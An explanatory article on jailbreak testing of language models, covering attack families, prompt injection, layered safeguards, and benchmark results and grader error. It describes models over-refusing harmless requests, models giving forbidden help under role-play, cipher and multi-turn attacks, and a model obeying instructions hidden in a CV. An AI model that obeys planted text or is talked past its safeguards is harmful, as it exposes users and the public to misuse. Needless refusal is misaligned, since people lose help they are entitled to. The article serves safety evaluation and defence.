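# Jailbreak testing of language models and layered defences against jailbreaks

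## What a jailbreak is, how compliance is tested and what the defensive layers are

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer these models to the public set rules for their use, and a jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to produce what those rules forbid, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon or code for breaking into a computer system. A model that refuses a blunt request may still answer a disguised one, so companies, government institutes and academic researchers also write jailbreaks and run them against models. Security specialists call this kind of authorised attack red-teaming.

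Developers have responded by putting further safeguards around the model. Safeguards are all the measures a developer takes to prevent misuse, from training to account bans. A layered defence, also called defence in depth, is one in which a harmful request has to get past several safeguards.

### Where a model's rules come from

The rules begin as a written usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. The policy has no effect on the model by itself, so the developer has to train the model to follow it. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, gives a model broad abilities but no safety rules, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. Refusal training comes afterwards. Developers train the model to imitate examples of good conduct,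 including refusals of forbidden requests. They also have people compare pairs of answers and reward the model for producing the kind that people prefer. Increasingly, they have another AI system compare the answers against written principles. Finally, the developer, or a company that builds a product on the model, can add a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's messages and normally hidden from the user.

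Safety training no longer always teaches models to refuse. OpenAI trained its o3 model to refuse, but trained GPT-5 Thinking to give "safe completions". *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes this method, which rewards the most useful answer that stays within the policy, so a doubtful request may get a partial answer instead of a refusal. In both cases, the safeguard is the model's own trained behaviour.

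The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour without altering its underlying capabilities. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, so a jailbreak only has to make its trained tendency to help outweigh its trained tendency to refuse. The usual account of how this happens comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), which identified two weaknesses. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict strongly with the training to follow instructions. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers a much wider range of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms that safety training never covered. It can still answer requests in those forms, but it may not refuse them.

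Mismatched generalisation may also explain why jailbreaks are hard to patch. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that attacks a model resists individually can succeed when combined, because the safety training didn't cover the combination. Developers can add more examples, but heavier safety training tends to cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests such as ordinary medical questions.

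### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer's rules, whereas in a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user or the developer by planting text that the model will later read. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) catalogues the channels through which planted text can arrive, including web pages, files and the output of other software.

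In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction instead of the recruiter's. This can happen because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them. The recruiter has broken no rule and the approval contains nothing dangerous, so a filter that looks for weapons instructions would find nothing to block.

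Papers differ on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) treats jailbreaking as one kind of prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes the two by the attacker's goal. However, its category of "direct" prompt injection, in which a user's own message overrides the system prompt, overlaps with jailbreaking as most people use the word.

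### The four parts of a compliance test

A compliance test measures how often a system follows its rules under attack. It needs a set of forbidden requests, a set of attacks that transform those requests, and a grader that decides whether each answer broke the rules.

The harmful requests used in jailbreak tests usually come from published collections. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) merged five of these collections and removed near-duplicates, which left 417 harmful requests in 10 categories. It paired each one with a harmless request on the same topic. Without the harmless requests, a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

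Researchers sort the attacks in different ways. Xin and colleagues use five classes, while Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, use seven. Four broad families cover most of the ground:

- Role-play attacks present the request as part of a fiction, or give the model a character to whom the rules supposedly do not apply.
- Obfuscation attacks disguise the wording so that the model can still work out the request but the safeguards fail to recognise it.
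- Gradual escalation starts from innocent questions and approaches the forbidden one over several turns, so that no single message looks alarming.
- Automated search uses a program, often a second language model, to generate and refine prompts until one works.

Skilled attackers combine these techniques. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen use ciphers to obscure both the request and the answer, and some of the 28 combine several techniques.

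That study applied each jailbreak as a fixed template, so its attacks were static. An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence it meets. Static attacks are easy to repeat and allow a fair comparison between models, but a developer can patch a model against those exact prompts, and a good score then gives little assurance that the model will resist an attacker who reads each refusal and tries something else. Adaptive attacks are the norm in the research literature. About two thirds of the 34 attack methods that Xu and colleagues compare rely on repeated feedback from the target. Some of these need only the model's answers, which any customer can see, while others need access to its internal workings.

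Jailbreaks also differ in how many forbidden requests they work on. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak works on many requests without being redesigned for each, though the threshold for "many" varies between tests. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the most worrying kind as one that gets detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a domain. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concentrates on these because it expects a would-be weapon maker without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It acknowledges that its protection is weaker where a small amount of help would be enough.

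The grader can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, and all of these make mistakes that carry over into the scores. Xu and colleagues give a formal definition that shows where the grader fits. Take a harmful request *P*<sub>harm</sub> that the safety-trained model *M* would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation *T* to get a jailbreak prompt, and the model returns a response *R*:

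*P*<sub>j</sub> = *T*(*P*<sub>harm</sub>)

*R* = *M*(*P*<sub>j</sub>)

The jailbreak succeeds if

Judge(*R*, *P*<sub>harm</sub>) = true.

The judge compares the response with the original request, never with the transformed prompt, because the new wording may hide what the attacker wanted. If the transformed prompt asked for a story, for example, a judge using that prompt could pass the response as harmless even if the story contained the forbidden instructions.

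Attack success rate is then the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes. With *N* attempts, and *S*<sub>k</sub> equal to 1 if attempt *k* succeeds and 0 if it fails,

attack success rate = (*S*<sub>1</sub> + *S*<sub>2</sub> + … + *S*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*.

Suppose an evaluator tries four attacks on each of 50 forbidden requests, making 200 attempts, and the grader finds forbidden help in 18 answers. The attack success rate is 18/200, or 9 per cent. If those 18 successes are spread over 12 requests, someone who can try all four attacks would get an answer to 12 of the 50 requests, or 24 per cent. If a single attack instead produced all 18 successes, its own rate would be 36 per cent and the other three would each have a rate of zero. A 9 per cent attack success rate is compatible with all of these figures, so a percentage means little until the reader knows what the evaluator counted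 as an attempt. Yet Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys judged attacks by success rate alone.

### Testing the model and testing the product

Testers can try to jailbreak the bare model or the whole product with its filters switched on. Testing the bare model measures how well its training alone resists jailbreaks. This matters most when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters. Testing the product measures what an ordinary customer could extract from it.

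Xin and colleagues represent the product as a filter, then a model, then a second filter. An attack counts as successful only if the first filter lets the prompt through, the second lets the answer through, and the answer is harmful. They tried ten well-known attacks on models including the small open model Mistral-7B and checked which prompts and answers various filters would have caught. Filters could make a very large difference. One automated attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time against Mistral-7B without filters, yet five of the six filters compared let none of its attempts through, and the sixth let through 22 per cent. A code-based attack succeeded only 42 per cent of the time against the same model without filters, but OpenAI's moderation filter caught neither the prompt nor the answer in 64 per cent of its attempts.

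They found that at least one filter could detect nearly every technique, and concluded that earlier studies of models without filters had probably overstated the danger to real products. I would limit that conclusion, because most of these attacks came from researchers trying to beat a model that had no filter. The result is good evidence that the filters can detect attacks that predate them, but much weaker evidence about how they would perform against an attacker who adapts to them.

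Developers have reason to test safeguards both individually and together. The Frontier Model Forum notes that individual tests locate a weakness precisely and early, while combined tests can expose failures in the interaction between components that each work correctly alone.

### The layers in the order a request meets them

Few products have every layer, and developers arrange them differently. A request to a heavily defended product would pass through access controls, an input classifier, the trained model, monitors on the model's internal activity and an output classifier. Cross-conversation review and account enforcement follow, usually after the user has the answer.

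Access controls determine who may use a model, and with which restrictions, before the user sends any text. They include identity checks, tiers of access and staged releases. These controls use evidence about who is asking, which the wording of a request cannot supply because a vaccine researcher and an impostor can type the same question. Anthropic manually vets customers who need a model without its real-time classifiers' restrictions, checking the organisation's legitimacy and information security. Exempting organisations makes them targets, and the company pays outside firms to watch for credentials stolen from them.

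An input classifier is a smaller automated system that checks the prompt before the model answers. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) includes a survey of defences that describes two kinds: some look for statistically odd text, and others are language models trained to recognise harmful requests. An input classifier can block a request before the model generates any text. Because it is separate from the main model, a prompt that exploits the main model's tendency to help may not work on it. However, it has to judge a request without knowing what the answer will contain, and an attacker can evade it by splitting a harmful project into steps that each look innocent.

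The next layer is the trained model, which is usually the best at interpreting complicated requests. It processes the whole conversation and the system prompt, and it can answer the harmless part of a request while declining the rest, whereas a simple filter can only pass or block. Most published attacks target the model.

Internal monitors examine a model's calculations while it works. The simplest kind is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each word. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) summarises research in which the activations associated with refusal cluster in identifiable directions that a probe can detect. Probes add little computation or delay, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that they can pick up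 a problem even when the prompt and the answer both look benign. Developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of a model, and they may fail on examples unlike their training data. Kumari's November 2026 article, *Explained*, describes classifiers of this type under development at OpenAI that can interrupt a response or block the model from using a tool.

An output classifier checks the model's answer. It can catch harmful instructions even when the attacker has disguised the question, because the instructions must appear in the answer to be useful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) page includes an October 2024 plan for a classifier that updates its score as the answer appears, so that it can act before the answer is complete. Ciphers are a threat here too, because an attacker who gets the model to encode its answer hides the harmful content from a classifier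 that cannot decode it.

Review across conversations looks for patterns that no single exchange contains, such as one project spread over many sessions. It runs outside the live conversation, so it can use larger and slower models than a real-time filter. In the Anthropic plan, a lightweight model scans traffic first and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, with human reviewers for cases that need judgement. People handle ambiguous cases better than software does, but they are slow, and letting them read conversations reduces users' privacy. The larger limitation is that review cannot take back an answer the user already has, although it can reveal a new jailbreak and supply examples for retraining the classifiers.

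Account enforcement acts on the user instead of the text. A developer can end a session, suspend an account or, in severe cases, go to the police. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists account-level enforcement among GPT-5's safeguards, along with safety identifiers for customers who use the model through OpenAI's API. Because this layer can draw on an account's history, repeated blocked attempts can count against a user. That makes adaptive attacks harder, since they depend on trying again after a refusal. However, an attacker can escape enforcement by spreading the work over several accounts, or opening a new one after a ban, unless the access controls tie those accounts to the same person.

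## Standard benchmarks and the graders they depend on

A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing systems on the same terms. MLCommons, a non-profit industry association, runs one called AILuminate, which measures how often a model gives hazardous answers to plain requests. In October 2025, *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues) introduced a draft jailbreak version, v0.5, which puts the same requests to the same model twice, first plainly and then with a jailbreak attack.

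### AILuminate and the Resilience Gap

The test starts from 1,200 requests in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, hate and privacy. The evaluator sends each request to the model, and a grader, itself a language model, labels the answer violating or non-violating. The share of non-violating answers is the safety score. A program then rewrites every request with every attack in its collection and sends the results to the same model. The same grader labels the new answers, with the original request in front of it. The share of non-violating answers in this second run is the jailbreak score, and

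Resilience Gap = safety score − jailbreak score.

The attacks in v0.5 either wrap the request in a template, such as a fictional scenario, or disguise it by encoding or translating it. All are single prompts built from English requests, and none comes from an automated search against the target model. MLCommons keeps the attacks secret, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly to protect the benchmark.

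MLCommons illustrates the gap with a model whose share of non-violating answers falls from 80 per cent to 60 per cent under attack, a gap of 20 percentage points. Suppose the model gives non-violating answers to 960 of the 1,200 plain requests. Ten attacks turn those requests into 12,000 attack prompts, and the model gives non-violating answers to 7,200 of them. The attack success rate alone, 40 per cent, would not show that the model already gave violating answers to a fifth of the plain requests.

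However, the gap averages over attacks, so it can hide one attack that works far better than the rest. If nine of the ten attacks leave the model at 65 per cent and the tenth brings it down to 15, the average is still 60.

The real results were very close to that example. Across 39 models, the average safety score was 79.9 per cent and the average jailbreak score was 60.1 per cent, so the reported share of violating answers roughly doubled, from 20 to 40 per cent. According to MLCommons, all 39 scored lower under attack than without it.

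MLCommons also converts the scores into five grades by comparing each model's share of violating answers with a reference model's. The results page, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, defines Good as 7.7 to 23.1 per cent violating, Fair as up to 46.3 per cent, and Poor as anything higher. Twenty-nine models dropped one grade and six dropped two, with five of those six falling from Good to Poor. Four kept their grade despite a lower score.

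The gap can mislead without the two scores used to calculate it. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 categories, at 6.4 points, but also the lowest score both without attacks (59.3 per cent) and with them (52.9 per cent). The models answered so many of these requests without attacks that the score had less room to fall. Hate had the largest gap, 25.7 points, but still scored above average under attack.

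All but one of the attacks cut at least one model's score by more than 30 points, but the weakest had a negligible effect overall. Each attack counts equally, so the weak ones shrink the gap. Because an attacker needs to succeed only once, Goel and colleagues decline to call their grades an assessment of risk. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to find a reliable jailbreak.

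The results also cover only open-weight models, so they are mainly evidence about trained refusal, which is one layer of defence. MLCommons drew the models from the top 100 on a public ranking in August 2025, skipped any that failed to run, and published the results without naming them. Goel and colleagues accept that readers might expect the newest hosted models to resist jailbreaks better.

MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark, with named models and a public leaderboard, in the first quarter of 2026. In February it published v0.7 instead, which contains a method but no scores. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. It sorts attacks into four families by how they work: small changes to the wording, encodings, open framing such as role-play,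 and the assembly or ordering of fragments. Each attack belongs in exactly one category. Without fixed categories, a model could appear to improve between versions only because the mix of attacks had changed. In June 2026 MLCommons still listed v0.5 as its jailbreak benchmark.

### Harmless twins and over-refusal

Jailbreak tests such as AILuminate's cannot detect over-refusal because they include no harmless requests. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, addresses this by pairing every attack with a harmless counterpart.

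FORTRESS has 500 public adversarial prompts on weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Experienced red-teamers wrote them in March and April 2025 while probing language models, and a second expert reviewed each one. The red-teamers spread their targets across developers, with about a fifth of the models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, because prompts written against one company's models tend to exploit those models' weaknesses.

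Each adversarial prompt has its own rubric of four to seven yes/no questions about what a harmful response would contain. Three language models from different companies answer each question, and the majority answer counts. A response's harm score is the percentage of questions answered "yes", so two out of five gives a score of 40. The model's average risk score is the mean over all 500 prompts. Unlike an attack success rate, it gives partial credit to responses that meet only some of the criteria.

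The twin is a harmless request about the same subject. For example, a request for an updated plan for a famous robbery is paired with a request for the history of that robbery. Another language model checks whether the tested model refused, and the over-refusal score is the percentage of twins refused. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---:|---:|
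| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6 |

These results are from 2025 and cover models released mostly between May 2024 and April 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of the 26 models tested. But it refused 109 of the 500 harmless prompts, while OpenAI's o1 refused 26 and had a risk score less than eight points higher. Much of Claude's lead could therefore come from a greater readiness to refuse anything on a sensitive subject, which an attack success rate cannot distinguish from skill at recognising harm. Readers of a developer's own refusal scores, such as OpenAI's, also need to know how often the model refuses harmless prompts.

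Across the 26 models, lower risk usually went with more over-refusal. Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused far fewer harmless prompts but gave riskier answers to the adversarial ones. The trade-off is not fixed, since Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash did relatively badly on both measures, while o1 did fairly well on both.

The twins are a fairly easy test. Many ask for historical or educational information, so a low over-refusal score is weak evidence of how a model would treat a chemist with a detailed professional question. The adversarial half is also limited, because its prompts are static and each gets only one attempt. Knight and colleagues also calculated the score for an attacker who could send each prompt to whichever model handled it worst. That score was 89.0, well above the 78.05 of DeepSeek-R1, the weakest single model, so even DeepSeek-R1's score understates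 what an attacker with a choice of models could obtain.

### How grader error enters the score

Goel and colleagues tested five candidate graders for AILuminate on 921 items with known labels, to which they had applied all the attacks. The grader they chose passed 17.1 per cent of violating answers as safe and flagged 29.7 per cent of safe answers as violating. The others had more lopsided errors or missed too many violating answers. One missed 84.8 per cent of the violating answers, and another flagged 75.9 per cent of the safe ones. Goel and colleagues preferred false alarms to misses. They acknowledged that the accuracy was too low for a full release, but argued that the grader was stable enough for comparing models.

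A short formula shows what such errors do. Let *v* be the true share of violating answers, *m* the share of violating answers that the grader misses, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then

reported share = (1 − *m*)*v* + *f*(1 − *v*).

With *m* = 0.171 and *f* = 0.297, a model that never gave a violating answer would still get a reported share of 29.7 per cent. But the average reported share without attacks was only 20.1 per cent, so the published error rates cannot hold for plain requests. The grader must have raised fewer false alarms on them.

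Grader errors can distort the Resilience Gap. Using the same grader for both runs cancels its errors only if it is equally wrong in both. If attacks make it flag more safe answers, some of the gap comes from the grader rather than the models. Putting the reported 39.9 per cent under attack into the formula gives a true share of about 19 per cent. That estimate is too rough to replace the published figure, because the 921 items may not resemble the answers of the 39 models, and Goel and colleagues give no separate error rates for plain requests. But the error could be as large as the gap. Grader bias could also explain why every model got worse, since it would shift all 39 scores in the same direction. Drops of more than 30 points from a single attack are harder to explain this way.

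MLCommons reached a similar view of its own grader. Maple and colleagues explain that they withheld comparative results from v0.7 because an average accuracy figure doesn't show how a grader performs on each kind of attack. Without that breakdown, a low score could mean that the model is weak or that the grader makes errors on one type of attack.

### Answers that only sound compliant

Some graders disagree because they define success differently. Early studies often counted any answer that did not open with a stock refusal phrase as a success. But a model under attack may accept the role it has been given, promise to help, and then produce generalities or invented details. Souly and colleagues introduced the StrongREJECT grader in a 2024 paper on these "empty jailbreaks", in response to the objection that they should not count as successes. StrongREJECT gives a refusal zero and rates every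 other answer on how specific and how convincing it is.

Someone who asks for weapon instructions and receives a confident answer with no usable information is no closer to a weapon. Counting that answer as a success inflates the attack success rate and favours attacks that make a model write long answers over attacks that extract real help. It could also lead a developer to block more requests to stop answers that were never dangerous. StrongREJECT does not entirely remove the problem, because an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong. The FORTRESS rubrics come closer to testing substance because they check whether an answer contains particular pieces of information, but someone has to write a new rubric for every prompt.

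In September 2026, Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared StrongREJECT with five other graders that recur in jailbreak research:

- HarmBench uses a classifier trained to recognise specified harmful behaviours.
- JailbreakBench asks a language model for a single overall verdict.
- JailbreakRadar asks a language model to check three criteria, and can count incomplete or fictionalised help as a success.
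- JADES splits the forbidden request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.
- JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of the answer before judging them.

Mu ran five of the six graders on the same language model, so that differences between them would come from their methods, and ran the sixth, HarmBench, with its own classifier.

The human labels came from two existing collections. The first has 400 answers from four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Three people labelled each answer, and Mu counted partial successes as successes. The second has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini and leaves out refusals, which makes it harder to grade. Human labellers marked 73 of these answers as successes.

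JADES agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3 per cent of the first collection and 95.2 per cent of the second. StrongREJECT came next, with 89.5 and 93.0 per cent. JailbreakBench agreed with the labels on 85.5 per cent of the second collection, but a grader that called every answer a failure would have agreed on 78 per cent.

The counts behind those percentages can be reconstructed from the published rates. On the second collection, JailbreakBench reported about 85 successes, of which 30 were wrong, and missed 18 real ones. Its attack success rate would have been 26 per cent, close to the humans' 22 per cent, because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out. JADES reported about 77 successes, of which 10 were wrong, and missed six. A grader can therefore get the overall rate roughly right while misjudging many of the individual answers, which a developer needs in order to find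 and fix a weakness.

Mu did not re-rank attacks or defences under each grader, so the study does not show whether the choice of grader changes which one ranks higher. By the formula above, if *m* and *f* are the same for every attack, a grader that is better than chance narrows the gaps between the reported rates but keeps their order. The order can change when the error rates differ between attacks. Suppose one attack truly succeeds 20 per cent of the time and another 25 per cent, and the grader misses a tenth of the real successes in both cases. If it wrongly flags 20 per cent of the failed answers from the first attack and only 5 per cent from the second, it reports 34 per cent for the first and 26 per cent for the second, and the weaker attack appears stronger.

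MLCommons (2026) says that its work on v0.7 showed how average scores can hide systematic blind spots of this kind, though it published no error rates by attack family. A changed ranking is therefore plausible, but none of these studies has demonstrated one.

Mu's ranking of the graders also calls for some caution, because all the labelled answers come from models of 2023 and 2024, and each collection comes from a team that also built one of the graders. JADES had the advantage of being tested on its own team's collection in the first case, but it also led on the second, which JailMeter's developers assembled, so this advantage probably does not explain its lead.

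### One prompt or a whole conversation

AILuminate and FORTRESS grade a model's answer to a single prompt, so neither tests an attacker who adapts. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026), a Cisco study, tested 15 closed models with both single prompts and an attacker who adapts. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are unsafe on their own.

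The single-turn test sent 2,006 prompts to each model. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, using approaches such as role-play, gradual escalation and rewording a request after a refusal. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 per cent in the single-turn test and from 7.89 to 88.30 per cent in the multi-turn test.

| Model | Single-turn attack success (%) | Multi-turn attack success (%) |
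|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 |

The models ranked very differently on the single-turn and multi-turn tests. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off had almost identical single-turn rates, yet Nova had the lowest multi-turn rate in the study and Grok had the highest. Switching on Grok's reasoning mode halved its multi-turn rate, so a model's name alone does not fully identify what an evaluator tested. Averages over all the multi-turn approaches also hide variation, because the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 points apart within every approach.

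Attack success rose for most models in conversation but fell for all three Amazon Nova models. That reversal is a reason not to attribute each difference to the extra turns alone. Conley and Chang report different harm categories for the two tests, so some of the change may come from the requests. The single-turn rate is also a share of separate prompts, while the multi-turn rate is a share of attacks, with about five attacks per conversation. Attacks within one conversation are not independent, so the multi-turn figures are less certain than the number of attacks suggests.

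Conley and Chang do not report how reliable their labels are, a serious omission given how much grader error can change a score. They also tested the models without product filters, so the results do not measure a layered defence.

Conley and Chang cite outside studies that support the idea that persistence helps an attacker. Singhania and colleagues (2025) found models 71 per cent more vulnerable after five turns than after one, and an automated attacker built by Chen and colleagues (2025) succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time within five turns. Both papers predate GPT-5.4 and several other models in Cisco's test, so they cannot confirm the test's ranking of models.

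## FAR.AI's leaderboard: the cost of finding a working jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit based in Berkeley, California, released its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. The leaderboard estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find one reliable jailbreak, and compares four hosted models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report that they sent every attack through the companies' own paid interfaces, so their study, unlike Cisco's, tested each model together with any filters its developer runs around it.

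### Building and scoring the attacks

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, plus a few of their own. They adapted most of them because developers patch the exact wording of well-known prompts. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in The Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that almost none of the techniques works alone. FAR.AI therefore built a tool that combines them. Each attack starts from one of 23 techniques that can carry a forbidden request and adds some of the other 44, which gives more than 100 million valid combinations.

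The tool drew 1,000 of these at random. One experienced red-teamer put together another 500, choosing the additions that tend to work in practice but not tailoring them to any model. Both sets cover the 23 starting techniques evenly. All the attacks are static, including those with a scripted follow-up message.

The attacks used 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are requests for specific technical information with no reason given, and outside experts reviewed all of these. In the other half, the harmful purpose is obvious.

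Running 1,500 attacks on 360 requests would take 540,000 prompts per model, so FAR.AI filtered the attacks in three stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four in a domain. It then tried these on 24 new requests in that domain and kept those that succeeded on half. Finally, it ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the 72, or 54 requests, in at least one domain. The filtering should lose few real jailbreaks, since an attack that works exactly three quarters of the time would fail the first stage only about 3 per cent of the time.

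The grader, the language model GPT-5.4 mini, checked whether each answer complied, whether it addressed the original request, and how many items it contained from a checklist of harmful details. An answer had to pass on all three to count as a successful attack. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the grader counted 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6 per cent of the successful ones. FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore probably too low. MLCommons chose a grader that was more prone to false alarms than to misses.

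### Two models broke and two held

| Model | Random search (of 1,000) | Expert-guided (of 500) | Total | Headline cost of finding one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting and ran Grok and Gemini at their highest settings. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have favoured Grok and Gemini, the two models that were jailbroken.

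On Grok, 77 per cent of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3 per cent of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46 and 1.8 per cent. The 448 jailbreaks on Grok reuse the same 67 parts, so they are not 448 separate weaknesses. The expert and random search did best in the same domains, which suggests that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

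The models' results were much more similar without jailbreaks. FAR.AI sent each plain request ten times and counted it as answered if any of the ten responses gave forbidden help. Grok answered 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. A test using only plain requests would have scored Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol the same.

Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini had a universal jailbreak in biology. Grader error may account for part of this, because the grader missed a third of the real successes among the biology answers that people labelled. If it missed a third at random, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would be credited with about 48, fewer than the 54 needed to count as universal. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since ten attacks reached the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3, but some biology jailbreaks may have gone uncounted.

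There is separate evidence that both companies defend biology more heavily. FAR.AI recorded how often each company's interface rejected a plain request before the model wrote anything. The table averages the rejection rates across FAR.AI's two sets of requests and adds a cost estimate for each domain.

| Domain | Gemini: requests blocked | Gemini: cost | Grok: requests blocked | Grok: cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
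| Chemical | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Biological | 99% | above $14,200 | 82% | above $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

The pattern suggests that a filter in front of the model protected biology, although FAR.AI did not switch the filters off to check. A filter that catches only some requests seems to help much less. Grok's interface blocked 39 per cent of the plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was its cheapest domain to break. Other defences can also be effective. GPT-5.6 Sol's interface blocked only about 1 per cent of plain chemical requests, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak there, so the model itself or a later layer probably stopped the attacks.

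Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to prepare. Harmful questions are also easier to tell from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge has industrial uses.

Fable 5's interface blocked every plain request in all five domains. The leaderboard has no harmless requests like the FORTRESS twins, so it can't be used to measure how much of that protection comes from over-refusal. However, Gleave found that a question about fermenting sake got him transferred to an older model.

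### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

FAR.AI calculated the averages of $58 and $278 by dividing what it had spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That works out to a total of about $3,700 for Grok (63 jailbreaks at $58 each) and about $5,000 for Gemini (18 at $278 each).

A real attacker would stop at the first success, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of a search that does. This attacker takes random combinations one at a time and tests each on eight requests. Any that succeeds on at least half goes on to a longer test of 103 requests, and the attacker stops when one passes that too. The expected cost is

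cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy.

If *s* is the share of combinations that pass the short test,

attempts per combination = 8 + *s*(103 − 8).

The number 103 comes from a standard calculation of how many trials are needed to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85 per cent of the time from one that works 75 per cent. Redundancy is at least 1, and it raises the cost when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because the attacker then has fewer distinct ideas to find.

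Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, a tenth of combinations pass the short test, one in 50 passes both, and the successes are all distinct. On average, the attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination and tries 50 combinations, for a total of 875 attempts and $17.50. Without the short test, the same search would take 5,150 attempts and cost $103. The saving is similar in the published estimates, where finding a chemical jailbreak for Grok costs $102 with the short test and $719 without it.

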